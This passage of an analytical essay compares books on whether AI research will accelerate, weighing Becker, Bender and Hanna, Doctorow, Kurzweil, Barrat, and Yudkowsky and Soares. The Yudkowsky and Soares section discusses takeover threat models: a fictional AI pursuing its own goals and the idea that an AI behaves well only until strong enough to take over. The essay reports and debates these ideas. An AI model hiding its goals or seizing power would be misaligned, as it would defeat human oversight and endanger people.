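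The answer then depends on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the whole economy, which Becker doesn't discuss. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.5 to 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips. That range is too wide to refute Becker, but too high for his figures to settle the question.

Third, he argues that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. He cites a 2022 study in which exponentially more computing brought only steady gains at predicting the weather, finding oil, and playing chess and Go. The game results are less discouraging than they sound, because the usual rating scale is logarithmic. More importantly, automated researchers would try to find better methods as well as using more computing.

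Becker also points out that intelligence has no agreed measure, so it isn't clear what "twice as intelligent" would mean. This is a serious problem for forecasts of a particular level of intelligence, but the feedback argument can avoid it by measuring something else, such as how much research a system does or how much compute a model needs.

Becker also spends many pages on Kurzweil's hopes for nanotechnology and his plan to copy the human brain, though developers of language models didn't need to copy it. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that an "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, might be imminent. By September 2026 it had not come, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still rising by about 15 points a year.

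Wood accuses Becker of attacking weak versions of his opponents' arguments. The criticism is fair for Becker's discussion of the brain, but Wood overlooks how clearly Becker explains the feedback loop. Wood argues that AI can keep improving because developers could still find better chips, more data, new architectures and new ways to combine reasoning with neural networks. But progress could continue for these reasons without speeding up.

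Wood's best criticism is that Becker uses disagreement about AGI as an excuse to do nothing, although Becker takes climate change seriously and has no patience with people who use disagreement among climate forecasts that way. The comparison has limits, because climate scientists have measured the process they are forecasting, whereas the reviewer in Communications of the ACM called forecasts of an AI catastrophe "purely speculative". Still, not knowing whether something dangerous will happen soon isn't a reason to assume that it won't. Wood also complains that Becker discounts people's views on AI because of their views on other subjects, such as when he dismisses Elon Musk's warnings because Musk is naive about Mars.

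Wood largely agrees with Becker on those other subjects. He accepts that technology billionaires overestimate their abilities outside their own fields and underestimate how hard it would be to settle other planets. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* presents the billionaires' vision as the book's main target. Horgan, in *The Singularity Cult*, praises Becker for examining that vision. ChatGPT surprised Horgan, and he now thinks the singularity deserves scrutiny because some of the world's most powerful people believe in a version of it. A reader can accept all this and still think that Becker underrates the chance of rapid progress.

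### AI as hype

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna object to treating "AI" as one subject. They call it a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying things, recommending products, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They argue that using one name for all of them makes each seem cleverer than it is. In an extract from the book, *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, they extend the criticism to "artificial general intelligence" and ask what the term even means.

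This is a useful warning against assuming that progress in one kind of automation means progress in all of them. A better chatbot, for example, doesn't make a facial recognition system more accurate. But the argument for acceleration is about a fairly specific kind of system: models that write and test code, and so affect the development of the next models. Whether Anthropic's pace doubled doesn't depend on what the technology is called.

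The book opens with a forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the participants for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna argue that such numbers are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact" and distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Even Christiano, who takes the danger seriously, says that no model or set of past events can supply these probabilities. But researchers can measure the pace of AI progress, if imperfectly.

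Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, when they felt they were at the height of a bubble. By Todd's estimate, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies then grew 4.7-fold in 2025. This doesn't prove that there was no bubble, since fast-growing companies can still be overvalued, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers were mostly buying hype. The blog post *"The AI Con" Con* complains that their book describes what AI could do in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the products they discuss. If so, the outdated facts matter, because the book argues in part that AI is not very useful.

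The book openly rejects the larger claims about AI, as the title of chapter 6 makes clear, "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". The reasons it gives in the preface and opening chapter are mostly about who profits from such claims. These are good reasons to check what a company says about its models, but they don't bear on whether AI can speed up AI research.

The harms that Bender and Hanna document are real however fast AI progresses. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. In February 2023, they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after a similar mistake. Officers could have avoided both arrests by looking at the pictures themselves. Woodruff, for example, was eight months pregnant, and the woman in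 the footage was not visibly pregnant.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026. He writes that adding chips and training data won't produce a superintelligence, just as "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". He expects the AI bubble to burst and leave behind small, free models that programmers and hobbyists run on their own computers. He thinks talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by making their products seem unstoppable.

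One admirer of Doctorow, who reviewed the book after taking a course on AI safety, objects that he ties superintelligence to consciousness, when a virus can do enormous damage without being conscious. The reviewer would accept a sceptical conclusion if Doctorow showed which step in the argument for catastrophic risk fails, but thinks he relies on showing that AI companies are greedy and their products unreliable.

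The comparison to breeding horses, which never produced a locomotive, would also fit only if developers just made the same models bigger. In 2024 they found a new way to train models to reason, which is more like engineers building the locomotive. The argument for acceleration is that AI will help developers find the next such method.

Doctorow has also compared worrying about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The comparison would work if the probability were tiny, but even Erdil's sceptical estimate for a software explosion is at least 10%, and governments regularly prepare for disasters less likely than that.

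According to the reviewer, Doctorow doesn't expect language models to get much better than they were when he wrote his book. That expectation already looks wrong, given the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores over the summer of 2026 and METR's findings at Anthropic. Of the five sceptical books, Doctorow's comes closest to assuming that progress will stop.

Doctorow's book is much better on work. It distinguishes a "centaur", a person whom a machine assists, from a "reverse centaur", a person who has to assist the machine, such as a warehouse worker who must keep up with an algorithm or a programmer who must review an impossible amount of AI-written code. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose more slowly than coding activity, apparently because people still had to review and prepare the code. Doctorow also cites a study in *The Lancet* in which doctors who routinely used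 AI to interpret colonoscopies lost much of their own skill. Faster progress would probably make both problems more urgent.

### Kurzweil and Barrat

Kurzweil addresses the pace of AI in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he keeps to his old dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The New Republic's *The Prophet* describes how he realised that machine-learning systems would soon improve themselves by designing more powerful neural networks, so his account includes this feedback loop. But he bases his timetable mainly on the falling price of computing.

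That price has fallen enormously, but not at an increasing rate. According to The New Republic, computing has improved 20 quadrillion-fold in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. The Spectator's figures for 2005 to 2024 work out at one doubling every 19 months. If the two sets of figures are comparable, recent growth has been no faster than the long-run average, whereas Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" requires the growth rate to rise.

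Kurzweil's argument depends on a new computing technology taking over whenever the old one reaches its limits. Becker objects that nothing guarantees the next one will arrive on time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to succeed silicon around now, but they show no sign of doing so. He also predicted that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40.

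Kurzweil attributes the slow progress of brain implants to worries about the safety of testing them on humans. He may be right, but this is the kind of delay his critics expect. Sam Kean writes in *We Are the Borg* (The American Scholar) that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes". Plants still take time to grow, and drugs still need tests in living bodies, however quickly a computer designs them. Kean therefore doubts Kurzweil's forecast that people will largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s.

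Kurzweil's forecasts about what computers alone can do have been much more accurate than his forecasts about bodies and materials. In 1990, for example, he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one beat the world champion in 1997. This pattern fits an argument for acceleration that starts with AI research, where most experiments run on chips, but it is a poor basis for expecting medicine to keep up.

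Kean also reports that in the autumn of 2014 the cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers were at least 20 years away from interpreting images on their own. Google released a program that did so a month later. Forecasts can be far too pessimistic about software and far too optimistic about nanotechnology, so an error in one direction is not evidence for the opposite view.

Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes its title from Good's phrase. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Barrat contends that generative AI could eventually lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people, and that it would probably destroy them. The number is open to Becker's objection because there is no scale for checking it. The reviewer finds few opposing views in the book and concludes that it "frightens more than it convinces". Barrat should include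 the best case against acceleration if we expect sceptics to include the best case for it.

### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares need an explosion

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has written about intelligence explosions for two decades, but Collier found that the book gives fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, only two sentences in the introduction and no justification.

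Collier thinks the rest of the book depends on the belief that AI will suddenly become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". That makes sense if the change is sudden, because researchers would then learn little about the system that matters by studying weaker ones. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, researchers can learn from each system before the next one arrives. Collier also traces the book's policy proposals to the same belief. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such a low limit is easier to justify if an AI could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware.

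Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't require a fast takeoff. He and Soares say the same in the book's online supplement. They consider rapid self-improvement "decently likely", but their argument only requires that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Even in the book's fictional scenario, the AI, called Sable, decides not to rewrite itself for now because it doesn't yet know how to make sure a smarter version would share its goals.

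The reply defends the claim in the title, because a superintelligence that took 20 years to build would be just as dangerous as one that took a month. It defends less well the claim that no existing plan can succeed, because 20 years of gradually stronger systems would give researchers many chances to test their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI too weak to take over may behave well only until it is strong enough. That argument doesn't depend on speed, but it is about AI systems' goals, and researchers could look for evidence of it during those 20 years.

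Yudkowsky and Soares also explain that speed affects how soon people need to act. In the supplement they joke that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to do the rest. Anyone who started paying attention only at the halfway point would have had almost no time left. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* applies this to policy. If a company could stumble into superintelligence overnight, it would be too dangerous to wait for more evidence, but the reviewer considers that the weakest part of the book's case. The reviewer also thinks the evidence is against people who call the danger impossible, because models keep improving on every available measure.

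As Collier points out, Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI systems have now spent years in that range. METR's report also describes more gradual progress than his early writings suggested, with an acceleration that has lasted about a year and people still in charge of the research. That doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

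Some of the book's critics were also too confident. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, compared that year's warnings of human extinction with the record of 2023 to 2025. It found no case of sustained recursive self-improvement and described current models as narrow and lacking the properties that would make catastrophe plausible. The first finding may still be correct, depending on what counts as "sustained". But METR estimates that the faster progress at Anthropic had begun about two months before the paper appeared, inside the company, where the paper's readers could not have seen it.

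### The books compared

| Book | Year | What it says on acceleration | Which of the four cases applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, *Artificial Intelligence* | 2019 | Superintelligence is possible but decades away, because machines lack common sense | Considered and rejected, partly on facts that have since gone stale |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | 2024 | AI becomes general one rung at a time, so a fast takeoff is very unlikely | Considered and rejected |
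| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 2024 | Progress keeps accelerating, with human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | None, but it takes continued acceleration too much for granted |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | 2025 | The feedback loop will fail because exponential trends end and ideas get harder to find | Considered and rejected |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 2025 | Predictions of superhuman AI are hype that benefits the companies | Rejected, partly on stale facts if its critic is right |
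| Barrat, *The Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | AI could become a million times more intelligent than people | None, but it gives opposing views little space |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but the case doesn't need it | None, but it barely defends fast takeoff |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | 2026 | More chips and data will not lead to superintelligence | Assumes that progress will soon stop |
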